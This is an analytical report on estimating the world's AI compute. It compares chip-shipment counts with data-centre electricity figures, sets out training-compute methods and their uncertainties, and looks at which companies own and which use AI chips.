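Both organisations get shipment data from the market research firms IDC and Omdia. Smith and colleagues explain that analysts at such firms derive chip numbers from revenue, average prices and the product mix, as Epoch AI does for Nvidia. The firms' counts therefore rest on much of the same evidence as Epoch AI's, although they also use information from server makers, chip factories and memory suppliers.

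The IEA states that it relies on these data. Its *Energy demand from AI* describes projected server shipments as the "key input" to its model, and its *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) names IDC as the source for both the stock of equipment and how intensively it runs. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes the IEA's method as a worldwide extension of Berkeley Lab's.

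The two organisations' agreement about the recent past is therefore unsurprising. The IEA's estimate for US data centres in 2024 is 183 TWh, only 5% below Berkeley Lab's, and both organisations estimate growth of 22% in 2025. Their central projections for 2030 are much further apart, at 426 TWh for the IEA and 649 TWh for Berkeley Lab. Smith and colleagues compared Berkeley Lab's projection with a similar earlier IEA projection and attributed the difference to assumptions about future shipments. Berkeley Lab has also lowered its estimates for past years, partly because the research firms reduced their GPU counts for 2023 and 2024.

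Those counts may still be too high. Berkeley Lab's model uses just over 7 million AI chips shipped to the United States in 2024, of which 73%, or about 5.1 million, were GPUs, mostly H100s and H200s. Nvidia and AMD sold roughly $107 billion of AI chips worldwide in about the same period. Even if all those sales had been to the United States, the 5.1 million GPUs would have averaged $21,000 each, below the $25,000 that Nvidia's figures imply for H100s and H200s. Either the data include many cheaper GPUs, or the count is too high. IDC also treats the world total of custom chips as if every chip were in the United States.

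Some electricity data don't depend on chip shipments. According to Spencer and Singh, company reports put the combined electricity use of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at 110 TWh in 2024, up 20% in a year, although Amazon's part is derived from its water figures. Ireland's statistical office publishes metered consumption for the country's data centres. Researchers can use these figures to check estimates of total data-centre electricity use, but to check a chip count they must first assume how much of the electricity went to AI.

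### The chip stock in terawatt-hours

When Epoch AI announced its estimate of 15 million H100e in January 2026, it put the chips' power at over 10 gigawatts. That is close to the 10.5 gigawatts that 15 million H100s would draw at their rated 700 watts each. Epoch AI says a whole data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips, so the sites would need about 20 gigawatts at full load. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh, so the sites would use at most about 175 TWh a year.

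A fairer comparison with 2025 uses the average stock during the year, because designers sold over half of all H100e in that year. If the older half of the stock draws 700 watts per H100e, like the H100, and the newer half draws 474 watts, like Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the stock's total power rose by about 68% during the year. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, the average was 78% of the closing figure, or 15.6 gigawatts for whole sites.

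| Average load | Closing stock, 20 GW | Average stock in 2025, 15.6 GW | Average stock as share of 485 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 175 TWh | 137 TWh | 28% |
| 80% | 140 TWh | 109 TWh | 23% |
| 60% | 105 TWh | 82 TWh | 17% |
| 40% | 70 TWh | 55 TWh | 11% |

At the 60 to 80% load that Epoch AI considers typical, AI chips and their sites would have used 82 to 109 TWh in 2025. This fits easily within the world total of 485 TWh for data centres, most of which goes to ordinary computing. But this is a very loose test, because doubling the chip count would give 164 to 218 TWh, which would also fit.

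The IEA's figure for AI-focused sites, just under 155 TWh, is a stricter test. The chip count accounts for about half to 70% of it. The growth rates are closer, at 68% for the chips' power and 50% for the sites' electricity use, although the first compares the start and end of 2025 and the second compares whole years.

### What could explain the difference

Chips sold but not running would widen the gap, because the calculation assumes the whole stock is in use. The January figure includes most sales only up to the end of October, so it already allows about two months for installation. If installation took six months, the upper end of Epoch AI's range, the estimate would fall by another 16%, to between 69 and 92 TWh.

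Finished servers can also sit unused until they get electricity. Spencer and Singh report that a grid connection takes five to ten years in many places and that new transformers take two to three years. They don't estimate how many chips are waiting for power, and shipment data can't show this. If a million H100s waited for a whole year, the estimate would fall by 7 to 10 TWh at the same loads.

Retirement has a similar effect, because Epoch AI does not deduct old chips from its total, though it thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years. If the stock's computing capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old provide only about 6% of it, and those more than five years old about 1%. Their share of electricity use is larger because older chips need more power for the same amount of computing.

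Evidence on how long AI chips last is contradictory. Smith and colleagues cite reports that they last only one to three years in some data centres, but also Google's statement that its eight-year-old TPUs are still fully used. Shortening the assumed life from five years to four lowers their estimate of total US data-centre electricity use in 2030 by 9%.

The load is probably the most uncertain input. Berkeley Lab assumes that training accounted for about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and inference for the rest. With the working times in the earlier example, the average load would be at most 53%, well below Epoch AI's typical range. At 53%, the average stock would use about 72 TWh, less than half of the IEA's figure for AI-focused sites.

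Experts disagree even about how much power an idle server uses. Some industry experts told Berkeley Lab that it could be as high as 50% of the rated power in commercial AI data centres, because operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chip company supported the original 20%. When Smith and colleagues raise both idle power and working time for inference servers to 30%, their estimate for 2030 rises from 649 to 782 TWh with the same number of chips. An analyst estimating the number of chips from electricity use could therefore be wrong by a fifth because of these two assumptions alone.

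Using the wrong PUE can also create a false gap between electricity figures and chip counts. Smith and colleagues put the 2024 average for all US data centres at 1.45, compared with 1.145 for sites serving AI. Using the average for all data centres instead of the AI figure raises the result by 27%. For Blackwell racks, Epoch AI's overheads for servers and other computing equipment multiply the chips' power by 1.74. Multiplying again by the PUE of 1.145 gives about twice the chips' power, which supports the factor of two in the calculation.

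Only a few things could explain the gap between the chip-based estimate and the IEA's higher one. AI-focused sites contain other equipment, and Epoch AI's count omits some AI chips, such as Meta's MTIA. Omdia estimates that nearly as many MTIA chips as Google TPUs were shipped in 2024. MTIA chips are slow, so they would add little to a total in H100e, but they still use electricity. Epoch AI may also have counted too few Blackwell chips, or the IEA may have started from shipment figures that are too high, as Berkeley Lab's GPU count suggests. Public data can't show how much each of these contributes to the gap.

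### Why grid-connection queues overstate demand

Future demand is even harder to estimate from electricity data, because projects can join a connection queue long before construction. In Texas, which publishes unusually clear figures, Spencer and Singh report that the queue for large electricity users rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 gigawatts in January 2026. About three quarters of the earlier total was for data centres. The state's record demand, across all users, is 85 gigawatts.

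Most of the queue cannot become running data centres soon. It exceeds the 226 gigawatts that the IEA expects as the total capacity of the world's data centres in 2030. Spencer and Singh also cite analysts who estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year worldwide through 2027. If three quarters of the queue is still for data centres, filling those sites with AI servers would take six or seven years of world output at that rate.

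Queues grow so large because a developer commits to much less by joining one than by building a data centre. The Texas total includes early-stage projects as well as those with planning approval. A developer that doesn't know where it will get power first also has a reason to apply in several places, so one future data centre could appear more than once. Many grid operators now ask for larger upfront payments and set stricter deadlines, which should remove some of the weaker projects. A queue could then shrink without any fall in demand for computing.

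Even a completed data centre uses less electricity than its connection allows. The IEA notes that operators often request too much capacity at first, and their data centres then fill up gradually. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use around 50% of their connection capacity on average, because sites need spare capacity for reliability and maintenance. On that basis, they calculate that all US data centres would need 148 gigawatts of connections in 2030, less than three quarters of the Texas queue.

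Britain has the same problem as Texas. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres there could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand. Queues can also omit real projects, because some developers plan to generate all their own power. Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

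### Which measures are independent?

Two estimates confirm each other only if an error in one would not also appear in the other. If analysts overestimate the price of a Blackwell chip, for example, they will count too few chips, and an electricity estimate that uses their count will also be too low. An estimate based on satellite images of the cooling equipment would be unaffected. Independent evidence can still be wrong, as the first Trainium2 estimate was, but comparing it with the chip count is more likely to reveal the error.

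| Measure | Main inputs | How well can it check a count based on chip sales? |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues' US electricity estimate | IDC and Omdia shipments, assumed load and lifetime | Poorly, because the shipments rest partly on the same revenue and prices |
| Spencer and Singh's world electricity estimate | IDC and Omdia shipments, assumed load and PUE | Poorly, for the same reason |
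| Hyperscalers' capex | Buyers' accounts, estimated server costs | Partly: the spending is independent, but the conversion to capacity uses similar prices |
| Memory and packaging supply | Analysts' estimates of suppliers' output | Partly: it sets an upper limit |
| Power estimates from cooling equipment | Satellite images, product specifications | Well for power, less well for chips, because the chip type often comes from purchase data |
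| Reported or metered electricity use | Company reports, electricity meters | Independent, but includes work other than AI |
| Chip totals published by Nvidia and Amazon | The companies' own records | Very well, unless the analyst has already adjusted the count to match them |
| Grid-connection queues | Developers' applications | Not at all, because they record plans |

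## What can be inferred from published AI models?

Some developers publish how large a model is, how much data they trained it on, or which chips they used and for how long. Outsiders can use these facts to estimate how many operations the training took, without chip sales or electricity figures. The estimates are good when developers publish enough, but the companies that train the leading models mostly don't.

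### Counting operations

If the size of the model and the amount of data are known, the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations per parameter. In training, the computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about four more operations per parameter, because the computer has to trace the error back to each layer's inputs as well as to its parameters. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token, an approximation that *Hugging Carbon* (2026) attributes to a 2020 OpenAI study. If a developer runs the same data through the model twice, the tokens count twice.

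A mixture-of-experts model contains many groups of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through just a few of them. Only the parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, count towards an estimate of training compute. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026) uses the active parameters to estimate its training compute at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 31 times as much.

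The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others in the text. This computation grows with the length of the text. Figures in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) show that training a model with 70 billion parameters took about 0.46 trillion operations per token in the first stage, close to the formula's 0.42 trillion. The last phase, which extended the model to texts of about 262,000 tokens, took 1.4 trillion per token. The long-text phases covered only a tenth of the tokens, so the formula is about 15% too low for the training as a whole.

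The other method multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, their peak speed and their utilisation. The peak speed has to match the number format used in the run. An H100 has a dense peak of 989 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, so an analyst who confuses the two will be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50%. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because developers seldom publish their utilisation.

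### Both methods on one model

The developers of Apertus 70B, a Swiss open model released in September 2025, published enough to try both methods. The model has 70 billion parameters, and they trained it on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) puts the main run at around 6 million GPU-hours. The run used Nvidia GH200 chips, which have the same nominal peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic as the H100.

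| Method | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The developers' own estimate | 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 million GPU-hours at 30% utilisation | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation | 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 million GPU-hours at 50% utilisation | 10.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The methods agree almost exactly if utilisation is assumed to be 30%, and differ by 70% if it is assumed to be 50%. Dividing the developers' estimate by the chips' combined peak gives a utilisation of 32%. Putting that figure back into the hardware formula would not test it, because developers usually calculate utilisation from the same count of operations, and the formula would simply return that count. The useful test is to guess the utilisation and see how close the result is. Here, a guess of 40% gives a result 27% too high.

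Outsiders often know even less than this. The 6 million GPU-hours exclude failures, downtime and the time spent loading the model. With these included, the developers estimate that training would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. An analyst who knew only the size of the cluster and the number of days, and assumed the GPUs ran at 40% of their peak speed, would arrive at 12.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the developers' figure. This estimate would put the model above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in EU law, while the developers' figure puts it below.

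Utilisation varies a lot between training runs. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on H100s in 2024. Utilisation for Apertus 1.5's 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 20 to 33%, partly because the supercomputer centre limits each chip's power. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% on Nvidia A100s, so assuming 30 to 50% would overstate that model's compute by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4.

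Mixture-of-experts designs may lower utilisation further. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that average utilisation in experiments with small models fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32. If the same happens in large models, estimates that assume the utilisation of older designs will overstate the compute of newer ones.

### Epoch AI's model database

The main public collection of these estimates is Epoch AI's database of AI models, which had 3,731 entries in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Records*. To be included, a model must be reliably documented, learn from data and have actually been trained. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists further criteria for "notable" models, such as over 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance, or a training cost above $1 million or 1% of the most expensive model's cost, whichever is higher.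 About 30% of the entries qualify as notable.

The database lists training compute for 1,429 models, or 38% of its entries. It lists the number of chips for 23%, the training time for 15% and the utilisation for only 63 models, so nearly every hardware-based estimate in the database depends on an assumed utilisation.

Epoch AI labels each entry by how uncertain it is. The true value has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of a "Confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "Likely" one and a factor of about 31 of a "Speculative" one. A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has a 90% range of about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These ranges are cautious for well-documented models. For Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI's two methods give 7.7 × 10²³ and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a difference of under 10%.

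Adding up the training-compute column would count some work twice. If a developer builds a model on top of an earlier one, Epoch AI includes the earlier model's training in the new model's total. For instance, DeepSeek made its R1 model by training DeepSeek-V3 further, so the sum would count V3's original training run once for each model.

### When developers disclose nothing

For some models with no usable details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from scores on benchmarks, standard tests of what a model can do. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to convert the score of the model with unknown compute into a compute estimate, and takes the median of these estimates.

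Epoch AI tested this method by withholding the known compute of some models and then estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. For the largest Llama 3 model, it gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

The test could only include models with published details, and closed models may differ from these. Developers also keep finding ways to get better results from the same compute, so an estimate based on older models tends to be too high for a newer one. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the extra compute they use while answering raises their scores.

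Estimates of the compute used to train a closed model can differ widely. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. That figure apparently comes from benchmark scores. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even 40,000 chips running for 90 days would perform 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation. At 50% utilisation, 100,000 chips running for 165 days would perform 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eleven times the figure in the list. Epoch AI considers its evidence on the cluster and duration better than its evidence on the number of operations.

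### The largest known training run

The largest published estimate of training compute is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4. Epoch AI also estimates that the training run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Epoch AI started from what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and made an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up the training. Both steps rely largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague".

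The two estimates are not entirely consistent. Performing 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 246 million H100-hours would require 57% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, which is above the typical range. The figures are easier to reconcile if xAI used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run. If it didn't, the estimate of operations is probably too high or the estimate of chip-hours too low.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released 14 months earlier, as the model with the largest known training run. None of the leading closed models of 2026 appears to have a comparable public estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run had grown at that rate since Grok 4, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. The lack of a run that size in the data could mean that growth has slowed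 or that developers no longer reveal their largest runs.

Knowing how many chips a company has is not enough to tell how much compute it used to train a model. At a utilisation of one third, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could have completed a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 20 days, but OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

### What the final run leaves out

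The database's training compute figures cover the run or runs that produced the released model. Those runs account for a tiny part of all AI compute. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. Together, the AI chips that designers had sold by the end of 2025 could supply that much compute in about 12 hours.

OpenAI's spending in 2024 shows what else a developer uses compute for. Documents that OpenAI shared with investors, later seen by journalists, listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research cost was spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumes means two. That makes $2 billion for research in 2024 and $5 billion for all research and development (R&D), including training. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs separately.

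| Use of compute, OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

These numbers are rough because the documents date from September 2024 and include a forecast for the last quarter. The finding that final training runs were a small part of R&D spending is more reliable. GPT-4.5's run was probably the most expensive, and even if its cluster size, duration and hourly price were all at the top of Epoch AI's ranges, it would have cost $1.2 billion, about a quarter of R&D spending. The inference figure presumably excludes what Microsoft spends on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

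In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the listing documents of two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. They found that final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share would be about 12% without its Hailuo family of video models, one of which, Hailuo 02, may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Z.ai's figure leaves out hardware that the company owns.

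These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations are probably different. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between tests. Final runs may therefore account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

Most of the remaining R&D compute goes to experiments at various scales, models the company never releases, and synthetic data, which is training material generated by other models. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says companies want to be sure their methods work before they commit to a long, expensive training run. Academic projects have similar overheads on a much smaller scale. The experiments reported in *LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, took about 34,000 GPU-hours, but the whole project took about 51,000, including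 preliminary work and failed jobs.

Synthetic data also makes it unclear what to count as a model's training compute. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, the small model's total could include only its own training, or also the compute used to generate the data, or even the compute used to train the large model. The large model may belong to another company. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Anthropic's compute produced those answers, so it wouldn't appear in MiniMax's R&D spending.

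### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones, is part of the final training. But the usual formula can miss it, because the token count that developers publish normally covers only pre-training, the main run on a large body of general text. Leaving out post-training, the stages that follow, used to make little difference. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

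That changed with the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for the new kind of post-training could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute in eight months, and a formula based only on pre-training tokens would then leave out half the total.

Companies rarely say how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Without the starting amount, readers can infer little about the total. A tenfold increase would add 9% to the total if reinforcement learning made up 1% of Grok 3's compute, and 90% if it made up 10%.

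The hardware method covers reinforcement learning if the chip-hours include it, but utilisation is even harder to guess. The model spends much of the time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than training. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix.

The training compute of a company's best-known model is a poor guide to the company's total compute, because one can fall while the other rises. For example, Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the figure for either model, so Epoch AI inferred this from spending, timing and performance. OpenAI had found that extra post-training on a smaller model gave better results for the money, and competition left it little time to do the same on a larger one. Epoch AI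 estimates, very roughly, that the new post-training methods achieve the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. Meanwhile, OpenAI's total R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Missing models, trends and countries

A database of published models can only include models that someone has made public. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) argues that the largest models of any period probably become known, while smaller ones may not. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable, so a count of notable models alone would have missed about half.

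Precise compute figures are often missing for the models trained with the most compute. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Nineteen of them come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Epoch AI rates none of its estimates for these 19 as high-precision, and eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no number. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had also passed 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI used to publish more: its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and training data. For GPT-4, three years later, Epoch AI had to use secondhand reports to estimate how long training lasted.

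The database as a whole doesn't clearly show this decline in disclosure, because its compute values are often outsiders' estimates. The share of models with a value can therefore rise even while developers disclose less. Since 2010, the number of notable models with a compute value has grown by 18% a year, compared with 12% for all notable models. In 2023, 44 of 70 notable base models had a value.

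Missing data can also change the apparent trend. When Epoch AI made its projections, the yearly number of notable models with a compute value had fallen slightly since 2021. If the fall is real, the long-run growth rate is 18% a year, which would imply 162 new models in 2030. If it only reflects models that Epoch AI had not yet added to its data, growth is closer to 25% a year, which would imply 310.

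The trend in training compute depends on which models an analyst follows. Epoch AI's fivefold growth rate describes the five largest models at any given time. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, but most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much. The trend among the largest models also depends on what a few companies disclose, because Epoch AI's estimates for the two largest known runs, Grok 3 and Grok 4, rely on what xAI chose to disclose.

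Comparisons between countries have the same weakness, because companies in different countries disclose different things. Four of the 33 models on the 2025 list are Chinese, and Epoch AI could calculate the compute for three of them from the number of parameters and tokens. Many of the American estimates came from benchmark scores instead, so any gap between the two countries partly reflects the difference in methods. If DeepSeek had published nothing about DeepSeek-V2, the benchmark method would have produced an estimate more than four times the compute the model actually used.

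Epoch AI's search was uneven too. It thoroughly reviewed the releases of seven companies, of which only ByteDance is Chinese, and looked for other Chinese models mainly on two Chinese leaderboards. It could easily have missed a large model that no one had entered there. The database also assigns each model to its developer's country, even if the chips that trained it were elsewhere.

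## Who owns the chips, and who uses them?

The company that trains a model often doesn't own the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing capacity, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs need. Epoch AI therefore keeps two datasets. One, described in *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), divides the chips sold among the companies that hold them and "tracks ownership, not usage". The other estimates how much running capacity is available to five leading developers, whoever owns it.

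### From sales to holdings

Custom chips are easy to assign to an owner. Epoch AI credits every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon up to the end of 2025. Nvidia's customers are harder to identify, because Nvidia publishes no list of them and sells many chips through server makers.

Nvidia discloses roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. For most of 2025 it attributed about 50% to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter to January 2026, it attributed "slightly over 50%" to a group that also included Meta. The five companies' combined share had fallen, because the earlier figure would have been around 60% with Meta included.

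Epoch AI then uses analysts' estimates to divide this revenue between companies. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, which Epoch AI converts to about 21% of data-centre revenue. Epoch AI also checks the shares against each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at its 2024 level of 11%, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI spending. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%.

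Because large buyers pay less per chip, their share of chips is higher than their share of revenue:

chips relative to revenue share = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. With a 50% share and a 5 to 10% discount, they get 3 to 6% more chips than their revenue share implies.

Epoch AI adjusts its estimates of each buyer's share to fit Nvidia's disclosures, so the total is better supported than the split between buyers. If Amazon bought more than Epoch AI assumes and Google bought less by the same amount, the total would not change. The evidence for AMD is thinner, and consists mainly of one research firm's estimate that Meta bought about half of AMD's MI300X chips in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI uses a range of 30 to 60% for Meta's share.

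CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI), discloses much more. It reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later, an increase of 1,472 watts per added GPU. For 2025 it reported only power, which reached 850 megawatts. Assuming CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e running, with an interval of 758,000 to 805,000. Chips awaiting installation bring its estimated holdings to 852,000.

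At typical rental prices, those chips would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Epoch AI's other check uses the computing capacity per megawatt at OpenAI's Abilene site and gives 734,000 H100e. That is only 6% below the estimate but outside its interval, which is probably too narrow.

### Holdings at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter gives the same five companies' share as "about two-thirds" and doesn't explain the difference.

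| Owner | Holdings, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Meta | 2.31 million H100e | 1.87–2.84 million |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 6.9 million H100e | not available |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 H100e | 811,000–866,000 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | about 550,000 H100e | not available |

The combined figure for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is 71% of 20 million H100e, minus the figures for Google and Meta. Google's lead comes from its TPUs, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts at almost 4 million H100e. The figure for xAI counts chips already running, while the others also include chips delivered but not yet installed.

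Epoch AI warns that overlapping intervals can make a ranking look less certain than it is. For example, if Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, its figures for all of Nvidia's customers are too high, but the customers' order may not change.

GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an Oxford University report in which nine companies control about 70% of the market for AI computing hubs. This also shows high concentration, but it measures shares of hubs rather than chips, so it does not confirm Epoch AI's similar percentage.

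As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's latest estimate of the five hyperscalers' share of total computing capacity, 71%, was for the end of 2025. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, chips added during 2026 would make up over 60% of the stock by the end of the year. If the five hyperscalers bought only 60% of those chips, their share of the total would fall to 64%.

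### How much the developers use

The estimates for users rest on different evidence for each company, and the quality varies a lot.

| Developer | Main evidence | Compute, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | its own figure of 1.9 gigawatts | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | an assumed share of Google's chips | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million |
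| Anthropic | OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 gigawatts | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | an assumed share of Meta's chips | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | company statements about its sites | 635,000 H100e | 587,000–787,000 |

Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed power into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. Its separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion is 1.64 million H100e, close to the figure in the table. The two estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending.

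The Anthropic figure comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, who might welcome hearing that a competitor has less compute. In the memo, Anthropic has about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but its reported 2025 cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. The difference may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

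Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind used 35% of that half, mainly to run Gemini models for businesses, and 57% of the other half:

3.42 million H100e running × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) = about 1.6 million H100e

Only the even split between the cloud business and the rest of Google comes from Google itself. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took roughly 40% of all Google's compute. Together, the two figures would leave only about 10% for everything else outside the cloud business, including consumer chatbots, search and advertising, so one of them is probably wrong or measures something different.

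Meta uses its chips both for its AI laboratory and for the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI assumes the laboratory uses about half, but calls this assumption "pretty rough". Epoch AI gave a slightly lower figure for SpaceXAI, 615,000 H100e, when it announced the dataset.

### Colossus 1

SpaceX's Colossus 1 site has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. SpaceX's AI laboratory, SpaceXAI (then called xAI), used the site until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. The chips count as SpaceX's holdings both before and after that date, but they move from SpaceXAI's compute to Anthropic's.

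Epoch AI's table of data centres lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in every row, including those for 2024 and 2025. Using those rows to calculate Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 would add 280,000 H100e that Anthropic did not yet have, nearly a quarter of its estimated total.

The same contract, worth $1.25 billion a month, also covers an undisclosed part of Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI and the coding-software company Cursor use as well. The size of that part is hard to estimate from the payment because the result depends heavily on the assumed hourly price. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, Google's price is about $4.50 an hour per H100e. At that price, Anthropic's payment would cover about 380,000 H100e, including 100,000 in Colossus 2. At $2 an hour, a price Epoch AI uses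 for xAI's own rentals, the payment would cover about 860,000, and Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 would be nearly six times as large.

### Tenants of tenants

A company that rents chips can rent them out again. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and sells it to its own customers. In 2025, 72% of CoreWeave's revenue came from one customer, listed in its accounts as "Customer A", which is almost certainly Microsoft. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the user of CoreWeave's Helios site, but Microsoft's customers may be running the models there. OpenAI rents from both CoreWeave and Microsoft, so even a correct list of CoreWeave's direct customers would not show all the CoreWeave chips OpenAI uses.

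Nvidia describes its own market similarly. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, it says that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks the company is very likely OpenAI.

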